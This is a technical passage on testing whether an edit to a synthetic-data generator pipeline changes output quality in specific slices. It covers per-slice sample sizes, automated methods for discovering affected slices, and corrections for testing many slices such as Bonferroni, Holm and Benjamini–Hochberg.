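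Muse and colleagues' software also starts with a small sample, running a few tasks from each slice on the new version. It then estimates which slices got worse and ranks them for fuller testing. Testing in that order found regressed slices earlier than testing in random order did.

### A slice plan for one prompt edit

Suppose another 3% of the seeds in the generator with 50 topics, 20 personas and 10 instruction types are unlabeled user requests. In the answer prompt for the instruction type "calculate", a developer replaces "Show every step." with "Give the result first, then the main steps."

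The reviewer fills in the prompts under both versions and finds that the prompts differ in 1,000 of the 10,000 combinations, all of them calculations. The question prompts are unchanged, but the judge and the filter run after the answer, so their results could also change. The reviewer gives both versions the same seeds and assumes a correlation of 0.6 between paired scores. As calculated earlier, 25 pairs are then enough to detect a shift of 0.5, and about 170 are enough to show that a slice has stayed within 0.2.

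| Part of the plan | Pairs per slice | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Calculate" items in each of the 50 topics | 25 | 1,250 |
| Extra "calculate" items in medicine and personal finance | 145 | 290 |
| The other nine instruction types, in each of the 50 topics | 25 | 1,250 |
| Fixed list of eight high-harm subjects | 170 | 1,360 |
| Residual slice (users' requests) | 170 | 170 |
| Total | | 4,320 |

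Medicine and personal finance get extra pairs because a wrong dose or loan payment could do harm, and a shorter explanation may make the error harder to notice. Grouping the first 1,250 pairs by persona also gives about 62 pairs per persona, enough to detect a shift of 0.32. All 1,250 pairs pooled are enough to detect a shift of 0.07 in "calculate" items as a whole.

Before the run, the reviewer decides to measure the length of the answers, the share that pass the filter, and the share with wrong results, which is found by repeating each calculation. The reviewer then looks for topics where errors increase or where answers shrink much more than in other topics. A drop in length alone is not a concern, because the developer wants shorter answers.

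For the other nine instruction types, both versions send identical prompts to the writing model, so those 1,250 pairs should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than chance would explain, something besides the sentence has changed, perhaps the hosted model or a setting missing from the list of edits.

The reviewer can also estimate the overall change by weighting each slice by its share. Medicine gets the same weight as any other topic of its size, despite its extra pairs. The eight high-harm subjects get no weight, because the reviewer wrote their seeds and the generator would not have produced those items. If calculations fall by 0.3 and nothing else changes, the overall mean falls by about 0.03. A random sample of 4,320 seeds would include about eight medical calculations, too few to reliably detect a shift smaller than about 0.9.

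## Can software find slices that nobody named?

A slice plan covers the labels that the generator provides and the subjects that the reviewer thinks of. A change can also affect a group without a label, such as questions that mention a sibling, or a combination of labels that nobody thought to test. Some programs search for such groups by combining the existing labels, while others work from the text.

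### Searching combinations of labels

Slice Finder, a program that Chung and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for groups of records on which a model makes unusually large errors. They suggest that it could also compare two models, by replacing each record's error with the second model's error minus the first's. For a generator, the equivalent number is the fall in score from the baseline's item to the candidate's item for the same seed. The search then works as follows:

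1. List every slice defined by one label, such as "topic = medicine".
2. Calculate each slice's *effect size*, which is the gap between its mean and the mean of all other items, divided by the square root of the average of their variances.
3. Take the slices whose effect size is above a chosen minimum, starting with the largest slice, and test whether each gap is statistically significant. Report those that pass.
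4. Add a second label to the slices that did not pass, and repeat. Stop after reporting a set number of slices.

The program never subdivides a slice that it has reported. If half of the medicine items fall by 1.0 and the rest stay the same, medicine as a whole falls by 0.5. With a minimum effect size of 0.4, the search reports medicine without showing which half changed.

Chung and colleagues tested the search by planting faults. They picked random slices of a synthetic dataset and flipped each record's correct answer with 50% probability. The search found the altered records more accurately than a decision tree did, and much more accurately than *k-means clustering*, which sorts similar records into a fixed number of groups. In census data on 30,000 people, two of the top five slices contained only 94 and 67 people, or 0.3% and 0.2%. This shows that the search can find small slices, but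 because nobody had planted those two, it doesn't show how many the search misses.

Rare labels can still disappear. When a variable has very many values, the program keeps the most common ones and puts the rest into a single "other values" group. Sampling has a similar effect. A search of 1/128 of the census data found mostly the same slices as a search of all of it (a relative accuracy of 0.88), but a sample that small contains on average about 0.5 people from the group of 67.

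The other three slices in the top five (married people, husbands and wives) contained largely the same people. *Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) avoids such repetition by building an ordered list in which each slice covers only items that the earlier ones left over. In a dataset of 101 animals, the program first separates the 18 without a backbone and then, among the rest, the 14 that do not breathe, nearly all of them fish. Its score also penalizes testing many possible slices.

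### Scanning for the most affected subset

A *subset scan* can combine several values of one variable, such as "medicine or law, written for a nurse or a student". It gives each possible slice a score and looks for the highest. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) uses a *likelihood-ratio score*, which measures how much better the data fit a higher rate inside the slice than the overall rate:

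score = the largest value, over all q > 1, of k × ln(q) − N × ln(1 − r + qr)

Here N is the number of items in the slice, k is the number with the outcome, r is the overall rate, and q is the factor by which the odds of the outcome are higher in the slice. Suppose the outcome is that the candidate's item fails a check the baseline's item passed, and that this happens for 10% of all seeds.

| Items in the slice | Items with the outcome | Best q | Score |
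|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (50%) | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 25 (25%) | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 1.6 | 12.2 |

The largest slice has the highest score even though its rate is only slightly above average, because with so many items, even that small a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

With 50 topics there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of topics, too many to score one at a time. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) describes a shortcut that works for certain scores. The program ranks the topics by how strongly each is affected, then checks only the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. That leaves 50 sets, which always include the best possible set. The program then does the same for personas, holding the chosen topics fixed, and alternates between the two until the score stops rising. This search can end at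 a slice that is only better than its neighbours, so *Automated Supervised Feature Selection for Differentiated Patterns of Care* (2021) repeats it from several random starting points.

The highest of so many scores will be large even if nothing has changed. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* (2018) sets the threshold by simulation. For the generator, a reviewer could keep all the labels, assign the outcome to 10% of the items at random, run the full scan and record the highest score. After 1,000 repetitions, the threshold is the value that only 5% of those highest scores exceed. If the threshold were 10, only the last slice in the table would count as a detection. No slice with fewer than five items could reach 10, because a slice scores at most 2.3 per item, which happens when every item has the outcome.

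If a reviewer compared every slice with a single overall failure rate, slices with noisy scores would look suspicious in every review, because more of their items fail by chance. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) describes a scan for groups where a classifier's predictions are systematically wrong. The scan compares outcomes with a set of expected values instead of a single rate, and a reviewer could estimate those values for each slice from a same-version run.

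The 2018 work on randomised experiments uses subset scans to search for the group of people a treatment affects most. This is close to the reviewer's problem, because the candidate version is in effect a treatment. But like Slice Finder, a scan can only use labels the items already have.

### Clustering the texts

Clustering does not need labels. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) measures the variety of generated ideas. It pools several models' outputs for one prompt, embeds each one, and groups the embeddings into 12 or 15 clusters with k-means. It then calculates how evenly each model's outputs spread across the clusters. A reviewer can do the same with two versions of a generator and check whether either is over-represented in any cluster.

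Because both versions use the same seeds, McNemar's test applies. It excludes seeds whose two texts fall in the same cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 42 texts from the candidate and 18 from the baseline, and 12 seeds have both of their texts in it. Of the other 36 texts, 30 are from the candidate and 6 are from the baseline, which gives a p-value below 0.0001.

This test mainly detects changes in what the texts are about. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) clustered 1,000 solutions to arithmetic word problems and got groups about time and speed, money, and counting objects. The groups stayed much the same when the researchers used an embedding model that accepts instructions and told it to represent the style of reasoning. Two pipeline versions with the same seeds produce texts about the same subjects, so each cluster would contain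 about as many texts from one version as from the other, even if the candidate had changed the tone of every answer about medicine.

The reviewer can instead treat each cluster as a slice and compare the two versions' scores inside it. This did not work well in Chung and colleagues' experiments on tables of census and credit-card data. The average effect size in their clusters was close to zero, because similar records do not necessarily share a fault.

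Rare slices are harder still to find, because they usually do not form their own cluster. With 6,300 seeds and 12 clusters, the average cluster contains 1,050 texts, or 525 from each version. A slice with 1% of the items contributes 63 texts per version, so a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in that slice moves the cluster's mean by only 0.06. Detecting that takes about 4,400 texts per version, eight times as many as the cluster has. With 100 clusters, the average cluster would be the same size as the slice, but its boundaries would not necessarily match the slice's.

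### Counting features of the text

A *sparse autoencoder* is a neural network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of *features*. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers normally use it to study the model itself, but Jiang and colleagues, whose toolkit first appeared in December 2025, use it to label texts. The model that reads the texts need not be the one that wrote them. They compare two datasets in five steps:

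1. Have a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) read every text, and record which of about 61,500 features each text activates.
2. For each feature, subtract the share of texts that activate it in one dataset from the share in the other.
3. Keep the 200 features with the largest differences, provided that the difference exceeds 0.03.
4. Have another language model write a new description of each feature from examples, then summarise the descriptions as at most ten differences.
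5. Have a judge model check every text for each of those differences, and compare how often they occur.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 different tones. GPT-5 then rated how well the top five features matched the true tone, scoring 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for neither. The average was 0.80, compared with 0.78 when they gave both datasets directly to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference. On film descriptions grouped by genre, the features scored 0.75 and the direct GPT-5 comparison scored 0.90. Both approaches recovered most of the known differences, but each difference applied to an entire dataset.

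A change in one slice might not pass the third step. If a slice makes up 1% of the texts and every text in it gains a feature, the feature's overall share rises by only 0.01, below the limit of 0.03. Even in a slice with 5% of the texts, the feature's share within the slice would have to rise by more than 60 percentage points. A reviewer can lower the limit, but with tens of thousands of features, many small differences will then pass by chance. The fifth step only partly guards against this, because it uses the same texts that suggested the differences.

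Another part of the toolkit is better suited to local changes. Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 chat prompts to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They looked for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that occurred together more often in each newer model. The prompt feature defines a slice, and the answer feature describes the change. One pair linked role-playing prompts with answers that treat objects as people, and the researchers confirmed this link using 185 new role-playing prompts they wrote. The same procedure would work for comparing two versions of a generator.

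The method also found that, in 10,000 synthetic examples used to train the open model Tulu 3, answers to mathematics prompts often contained "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. A language model that searched the same examples for unusual correlations, 1,000 at a time, did not find this pattern.

Jiang and colleagues also planted texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 10,000 ordinary ones. They report that the features recovered the combinations when the planted texts made up between 0.1% (about ten texts) and 1% of the total. A language model given batches of 1,000 texts was less reliable. At 0.2%, it found each combination in at most one of ten batches. At 1%, it found baseball rules written in slang in all ten batches but the Croatian texts in only one. The test used a single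 dataset, and the researchers identified the relevant results with keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji". A reviewer without those keywords would have to recognise the planted combination in a list of feature pairs, most of them irrelevant if the planted texts were rare.

A property that has no feature of its own will not show up. Goodfire, which trained this autoencoder, removed a large portion of the features for harmful content, so the toolkit is less useful for finding a rise in such content.

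The toolkit saves a modest number of tokens when there are only two datasets. In one such comparison, it processed 0.7 million tokens, while two methods based only on language models processed 1.3 and 1.7 million. The gap widened when the researchers compared several models with many others, because they could reuse each text's features. The toolkit then processed 3.5 million tokens, against 25 to 28 million for the other methods. A reviewer who compares every new candidate with a frozen reference could save tokens in the same way. With two datasets, the differences the toolkit found applied to about as many answers as those the language models found, or slightly fewer.

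### Comparing the probabilities of words

*BehaviorBox* applies a sparse autoencoder to a different kind of data: the probabilities that two language models give to each word of the same existing text. It combines the two probabilities for each word with an embedding of the word in its context, and trains an autoencoder with 3,000 features on the result. For each feature, it collects up to 50 of the words that activate it most. It keeps only features that have at least ten such words and for which the two models' probabilities typically differ by a wide margin. A language model then describes what each remaining feature's words have in common.

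The developers ran it on about 80 million words. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, had almost the same *perplexity* (9.86 and 9.80), an average measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Yet comparing these two families produced more distinguishing features than comparing models of different sizes or training stages. For example, Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo was better at predicting commas.

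Models that differ in how well they predict existing text may not differ in what they write. To check, the developers sampled 500 texts from the 13-billion-parameter version of each model and counted eight strings that the features had identified. Six were each significantly more common in texts from the model expected to use it more. One of the other two, "morrow" as in "to-morrow", did not occur in the samples, but it appeared 20 times in 5,000 Llama texts and never in 5,000 OLMo texts.

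The method can isolate very specific contexts, but its developers did not plant known differences, so these results don't show how many differences it misses. It also needs word probabilities from both writing models, and companies that host models do not always provide them. If a change affects only a seed list or a filter, the comparison would show nothing, because the writing model's probabilities stay the same.

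### Asking a language model to propose differences

A language model can also read samples from both versions and describe how they differ. The description may be wrong, or true only of the samples it came from, so it needs a test on other texts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a procedure around such a test:

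1. Sort the prompts into clusters by meaning, or use existing categories.
2. Have both models answer every prompt, and set aside some prompts in each cluster.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one cluster and ask for one sentence on how they differ.
4. Give another language model that sentence and an answer to one of the prompts set aside, without revealing which model wrote it. Ask it to score, from 0 to 100, which model the answer fits better.
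5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of sentences tested.

Pope and colleagues tried this on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with and without an instruction to adopt a persona. They used 36 personas and repeated the procedure four times for each. In every run, at least one confirmed sentence matched the persona, and on average 65% of the clusters produced a match. However, the instruction applied to every prompt, so the procedure had 35 chances to find the same change. The researchers had also chosen personas that are easy to express in open-ended text. The results do not show how well the procedure would detect a change in only one slice.

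Software could miss a rare slice when it samples pairs from a cluster or when a language model reads the sample. One of the three prompt collections that Pope and colleagues used has 23,679 prompts in 50 clusters, or about 470 per cluster. A slice with 0.1% of the prompts would have 24, about 5% of its cluster, so a sample of 20 pairs would contain one of them on average. A language model could easily treat that pair as an outlier.

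Even a correct description might not pass the final test. If the versions differ in only 5% of a cluster's answers, a perfect scorer would rank a random candidate answer above a random baseline answer only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In two of the researchers' case studies, the weakest descriptions that passed scored about 58% to 62%. Smaller clusters would reduce this dilution, but each would have fewer prompts for the test.

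The same approach can help name a slice once a reviewer knows something has changed. In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025), a language model compares prompts for which one image model adds an unintended detail and the other does not with prompts that show no such difference, then describes what the first group has in common. A reviewer could do this with the seeds whose texts changed most, then test the description on new seeds.

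### Measuring what the methods miss

None of these studies compared two versions of a complete generator, with its seed lists and filters. Two experiments come close because they changed prompts, which is a typical edit. Pope and colleagues added personas, and Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. With that system prompt, the share of answers that explicitly stated the aim of the problem rose by 23 percentage points. Neither experiment confined a change to one group of prompts, so neither measured *recall* (the fraction of real changes that a method finds) for changes in a single slice.

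A developer could measure recall by planting known shifts, as in the test of reviewers proposed earlier:

1. Run the baseline version twice on the same 10,000 seeds. The second set of texts stands in for a candidate version.
2. Choose a slice at random and alter some of its texts in the second set. Record the slice share and the size of the shift.
3. Remove the label that defines the slice, and give both sets to the program.
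4. Take the program's first ten findings. Count the shift as found if at least half of the texts that one finding picks out belong to the slice, and if they make up at least half of the slice. When a finding is a sentence, a judge model can mark the texts that fit it.
5. Repeat with other slices, and calculate recall separately for each combination of slice share and shift size.

Running the program on the two unaltered sets shows how many false alarms it produces. With 20 planted shifts for each combination of slice share and shift size, a recall of 50% has a 95% interval of about ±22 percentage points. Using 96 per combination narrows the interval to ±10 points, and five slice shares and three shift sizes would take 1,440 planted shifts. This is feasible because only the altered texts are new, and a slice with 1% of the seeds has just 100 seeds.

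The result should be compared with that of a reviewer who already knows which slice to check. A slice with 0.2% of the seeds has 20 texts per version, which gives that reviewer 80% power in the earlier laptop example. If a program finds only 30% of such changes, most of its misses come from having to search for the slice. The test should also plant different kinds of shifts, because a program that reliably detects a change of tone may have no feature for a manufacturer's name.

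## How should the results be corrected for testing many slices?

If a reviewer tests 100 independent slices at the 5% limit and the candidate version has changed none of them, five will look changed on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With 63 items per version in each slice, the largest of the 100 apparent shifts is typically about 0.48 standard deviations, nearly as large as the real shift of 0.5 that the reviewer hopes to detect.

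Running even a few tests without correction raises the chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons had a p-value below 0.05 in 19% of the simulations. The rate would have been 26% for six independent tests, but these were correlated because each model took part in three of them. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by six lowered the rate to 4%. In his comparison of six real models, only three of the five differences that had seemed significant remained so after correction.

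A correction can control either of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the slices tested. The *false discovery rate* is the expected fraction of false alarms among the slices flagged, with the fraction counted as zero when nothing is flagged. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed it as a less demanding standard in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. The two rates are equal if no slice has changed, because every flag is then false, but they differ when some slices have changed. For example, if a reviewer flags 20 slices and is wrong about one, the reviewer has raised a false alarm, but 95% of the flags are right.

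### Four corrections applied to the same results

Suppose a reviewer tests ten slices and gets these sorted p-values: 0.0004, 0.003, 0.009, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04, 0.13, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.88. Without correction, six fall below 0.05. The table gives the limits for those six under four correction procedures.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
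| 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| **Slices flagged** | **2** | **2** | **5** | **2** |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten slices, each is tested at 0.005. The chance of any false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is then at most the sum of the separate chances, 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, no matter how the tests are related.

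*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer slices. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at 0.009, which is above 0.05/8.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each rank by 0.05/10 to get a limit. It then flags the slice with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every slice that has a smaller p-value. Here the fifth p-value, 0.021, is the largest within its limit (0.025), so the procedure flags five slices. The reasoning is that ten unchanged slices would produce at most 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 false alarms on average at that limit, which is 5% of the five flagged.

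Benjamini and Hochberg proved this for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended the proof to a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a small p-value in one unchanged slice makes small p-values elsewhere more likely. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows any kind of dependence, but divides every Benjamini–Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. When only one slice out of many has changed, this is stricter than Bonferroni, which also allows any dependence.

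The choice of procedure can determine whether a study's main result counts as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. The trial's researchers had reported substantially lower hospital mortality with one of them, based on a p-value of 0.0095, but that was one of 15 comparisons of patient outcomes. The mortality result failed the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but passed the Benjamini–Hochberg limit, which was 0.013 because the p-value was the fourth smallest of the 15.

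### How many more items does a correction require?

In the example with 100 slices, one of which shifts by 0.5, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/100 = 0.0005. With 63 items per version in each slice, the power to detect the shift drops from 80% to 25%. To restore it, the reviewer replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula with 3.48, the value that corresponds to the new limit:

n = 2 × (3.48 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 150

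That makes 15,000 items per version for all 100 slices, compared with 628,000 for the aggregate test. The number of items per slice grows slowly as more slices are tested.

| Slices tested | Items per version in each slice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 10 | 107 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 192 |
| 10,000 | 234 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of slices adds only about 43 items to the sample each slice needs. A long list of slices requires many items mainly because every slice needs its own sample. Extra measures add fewer items because they use the same texts. Six measures in each of 100 slices make 600 tests, which raises the required sample from 150 items per slice to about 183.

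The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure barely reduces the number of items needed when only one slice has changed, because its threshold for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's. If ten of the 100 slices shift by 0.5, about 110 items per slice are enough to detect each shift with 80% power.

The reviewer can also divide the 5% unequally. Giving half of it to ten high-harm subjects and half to the other 90 slices lowers the requirement to about 120 items per slice for the first group and raises it to about 160 for the second. The reviewer must choose the split before seeing any results.

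With 100 slices, a Bonferroni correction lowers a significance limit of 0.05 to 0.0005. A permutation test with 999 shuffles can never meet that limit, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The test needs at least 1,999 shuffles, and preferably many more.

### Slices that overlap

Slices overlap when one example belongs to several of them, as a medical calculation written for a nurse belongs to a topic, a persona and an instruction type. Bonferroni remains valid for overlapping slices, but it is stricter than necessary because their results are correlated. Wang (2026), in *ATHOS*, measured this correlation in an HIV trial with 221 overlapping groups of patients. If treatment has no effect, the correlation between the results of two groups is roughly the number of patients they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. The correlation averaged 0.27, and the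 221 tests needed only as much correction as about 100 independent ones.

A reviewer can account for the overlap without calculating correlations by extending the single-slice label-swapping test. Each slice's statistic is its absolute mean paired difference divided by its standard error. Swapping a seed's labels affects every slice containing that seed, and each repetition keeps only the largest statistic across all slices. A slice's p-value depends on how many repetitions have a largest statistic at least as high as the slice's real one. The reviewer can compare this p-value directly with 0.05 because each slice is compared with the largest chance result across all slices. A *step-down* version removes flagged slices from later comparisons, which makes the threshold for the remaining slices less strict.

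The gain depends on the overlap. One of Wang's simulations defined 50 groups by characteristics that were either independent or had a correlation of 0.9. With correlated characteristics, his method had 50% power and Holm's procedure had 33%. With independent characteristics, the figures were 36% and 35%.

If a generator uses 50 topics and 20 personas in every combination, the results for different slices are nearly independent. A topic and a persona share one item in 1,000, so their results have a correlation of about 0.03. If calculations make up a tenth of the medicine items, the results for medicine and medical calculations have a correlation of about 0.32. The gain is therefore larger when the list includes combinations of labels or several related measures of the same texts.

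*Model-based simultaneous inference for multiple subgroups and multiple endpoints* (Vogel, Schaarschmidt and colleagues, 2020) estimates the correlations from the data, covering overlapping groups and several outcomes together. Its correction is always less strict than Bonferroni, but in the paper's simulations most versions of it produced too many false positives when the samples were small.

Standard corrections can also allow too many false positives when slices are small. Wang simulated 200-patient trials of an ineffective treatment, with about 1,500 groups and twice as many treated patients as controls. Holm's procedure with ordinary t-tests produced at least one false positive in 12% of the trials, and a resampling method did so in 40%, although the target for both was 2.5%. Some groups had as few as five treated patients or five controls, too few for the approximations used to calculate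 very small p-values to be reliable.

Shuffling labels avoids these approximations, but its exact guarantee applies only if the change has no effect. It does not cover a candidate version that makes scores more variable without changing their mean. In Wang's worst example, with 50 groups and three treated patients for every control, shuffling alone had a false-alarm rate of 6.4% instead of 2.5%. The problem disappears in large samples when both sides have equal numbers, which is another reason to give both versions the same seeds.

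### Slices inside other slices

When some slices contain others, as medicine contains medical calculations, a reviewer can test the large slices first and subdivide only those that are flagged. Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, describe geneticists who test individual genes only in gene sets that show an effect. Their own procedures work down one level at a time, applying a version of Benjamini–Hochberg at each level and loosening the significance thresholds as more slices are flagged at higher levels. They prove that these procedures control the false discovery rate under several kinds of dependence between tests, whereas an earlier method had a proof only for independent tests.

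For a generator, this order of testing can bring back the dilution that slices were meant to avoid. In the earlier example, a fall of 0.5 in medical calculations lowers the mean for medicine by 0.05. With 630 medicine items per version, a test of that mean at the 5% level has 14% power, so the reviewer would usually stop before reaching the calculations. A direct test of the 63 calculation items has 80% power before correction.

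The geneticists avoid this by testing whether any gene in the larger group has an effect. A reviewer can do the same by subdividing medicine whenever one of its ten instruction types has a p-value below 0.005. This keeps the false-alarm rate for medicine at 5% and raises the chance of finding the calculations from 14% to about 50%.

Another option is to test slices of every size together and tidy the list afterwards, for example by dropping "medicine" when "medical calculations" is also on it. Bogomolov and Nandi (2025), in *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing*, warn that this can break the guarantee on the false discovery rate. Suppose Benjamini–Hochberg flags 20 of 200 slices, with a p-value limit of 0.005. The expected number of false alarms is at most 200 × 0.005 = 1, or 5% of the list. If tidying removes 12 slices that repeat real findings,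 one false alarm would be 12.5% of the remaining eight. A procedure called Focused BH lowers the limit until the expected number of false alarms is at most 5% of the slices that remain after tidying. Bogomolov and Nandi add weights that recover some of the lost power.

Topics, personas and instruction types cut across each other, so they do not form a single hierarchy. Nandi and Sarkar (2021), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Complex Multi-Way Classified Hypotheses*, handle this case by multiplying each p-value by a weight that depends on all the groups it belongs to. If many combinations with the nurse persona appear to have changed, the other nurse combinations get smaller weights and become easier to flag. The method suits a change that affects a whole persona, but a single changed combination surrounded by unchanged ones would be no easier to flag and might become harder.

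### Searches with no fixed end

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both need the total number of tests, which a reviewer who keeps trying new slices cannot know in advance. The slice-finding program of Chung and colleagues uses *alpha-investing*, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Under the usual rule, a test at level a reduces the budget by a/(1 − a) if it does not flag the slice and increases it if it does.

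Suppose the starting budget and the reward are both 0.05, and the reviewer tests every slice at the 0.01 level. If the first slice is not flagged, the budget falls to 0.0399. If the second is flagged, it rises to 0.0899. With no discoveries, the starting budget would cover only four tests, leaving too little for a fifth.

Chung and colleagues use the whole budget on each test and start with the largest slices, because they expect most real findings to come early. If a test finds no significant difference, no budget is left for the remaining slices, so this policy is poor at finding a small change in a rare subject. A reviewer who cares about rare subjects can start with those where a regression would do the most harm and use a little of the budget on each.

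Chung and colleagues describe the guarantee as a 5% limit on the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of flagged slices. Benjamini and Hochberg had already pointed out that no procedure can keep that ratio at 5%, because when nothing has changed, every flagged slice is a false alarm and the ratio equals 1. They mention adding 1 to the denominator as a remedy but call it somewhat artificial.

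### Many faint shifts

Corrections for individual slices work poorly when many slices change slightly. Suppose 15 of the 100 slices rise by 0.25 and another 15 fall by 0.25, with 63 items per version in each. The aggregate stays level, and a Bonferroni correction has only about a 45% chance of flagging any slice. About 12 slices should have p-values below 0.05, compared with the five expected by chance alone. A reviewer who flags the pipeline change whenever ten or more slices have p-values below 0.05 would detect the effect about 80% of the time.

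*Higher criticism* makes this kind of count at many limits instead of only at 0.05. For each p-value p, in order, it compares the number of p-values that are no larger with the number that chance would produce:

HC = the largest value, over all ranks i, of (i − mp) / √(mp(1 − p))

For m slices, the formula for the i-th smallest p-value, p, is (i − mp)/√(mp(1 − p)), and the statistic is the largest value it gives. If the twelfth-smallest of 100 p-values is 0.05, the formula gives (12 − 5)/2.18 = 3.2. If the sixth-smallest is 0.01, it gives (6 − 1)/0.995 = 5.0, so the statistic is at least 5.0. The reviewer can find the threshold for the statistic by shuffling labels, which also accounts for correlation between slices.

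A high value shows that the versions differ on some slices but not which ones. In the example, three or four of the 12 small p-values would come from unchanged slices. To tell them apart, the reviewer would have to generate more items or look for something that the low-scoring slices have in common.

### A year of approvals

The error rates so far apply to one candidate version. If developers propose 50 harmless changes in a year and the reviewer keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% for each, two or three will raise a false alarm on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

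Holding the rate at 5% for the whole year is practical when the number of approvals is known. With 50 approvals, each gets 0.05/50 = 0.001, which leaves 0.00001 for each of 100 slices. This raises the requirement from 150 to about 221 items per slice.

When the number of tests is unknown, *online* procedures set the limit for each new test using only the tests so far and their results. A simple one gives half of the 5% to the first approval, a quarter to the second, and so on. With 150 items per slice, the power to detect a shift of 0.5 would fall from 75% at the first approval to 24% at the tenth. Alpha-investing can replenish this error budget, but only after discoveries, so a long run of harmless changes would still leave later tests with low power. A run of large, legitimate changes would make later tests too lenient.

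Neither pattern makes sense for an approval process, since a harmful change in December matters as much as one in January. Using a fixed 5% for each approval and recording how many false alarms it causes over the year is easier to defend.

### Screening first, then confirming on new items

A reviewer can reduce the cost of correction by testing in two stages. The first stage uses a lenient limit to pick out suspicious slices, and the second tests only those slices on newly generated items. In the example with 100 slices:

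1. Generate 63 items per version for every slice and flag those with p-values below 0.10. This catches the slice that shifted by 0.5 with 88% probability and also flags about ten unchanged ones.
2. Generate about 140 new items per version for each of the 11 or so flagged slices.
3. Test the new items alone, with a Bonferroni limit of 0.05 divided by the number of flagged slices, or about 0.0045.

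The overall power is about 80%, and the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. The two stages use about 7,800 items per version on average, roughly half the 15,000 needed to test every slice once with a full Bonferroni correction.

The second stage must use only new items because the reviewer chose the slices for their unusual results on the old ones. Every unchanged slice that passes the first stage shows an apparent shift of at least 0.29, but its expected shift on new items is zero.

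Splitting a fixed sample into two halves makes a real effect harder to detect. In 86% of Wang's simulated trials, a single analysis of 2,000 patients found the one group that benefited. Designs that selected groups in one half and confirmed them in the other found it in at most 55%. A reviewer can usually avoid splitting the sample by running the generator again, whereas researchers with a finished trial have no more patients. New seeds are best because the old ones may have contributed to the unusual result.

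A shift that the first stage misses gets no second chance, so the fixed list of high-harm subjects should skip the screen.

### Which error rate suits an approval gate?

A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed shift may reach a trained model. This favours a lenient limit, and Benjamini and Hochberg's advice also supports one. They argue that the family-wise error rate matters when a single false alarm is likely to make the whole conclusion wrong, as when doctors choose one new treatment from those that appeared to beat the standard one. They recommend the false discovery rate for comparing two treatments in many subgroups, with a separate decision for each. A reviewer who decides slice by slice which items to read is in much the same position.

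Controlling the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate does not raise the chance of stopping a harmless candidate. If no slice has changed, the two rates are equal, so controlling either at 5% limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

There is more reason to control the family-wise error rate when the candidate changes many slices on purpose. Suppose 50 of 100 slices change so much that their p-values are almost zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold rises to about 0.026, and about 1.3 unchanged slices are flagged on average, compared with 0.025 under Bonferroni. The extra false alarms hardly matter if a person reads items from every flagged slice. They matter more if a flag automatically blocks the change or starts an investigation of the developer who proposed it.

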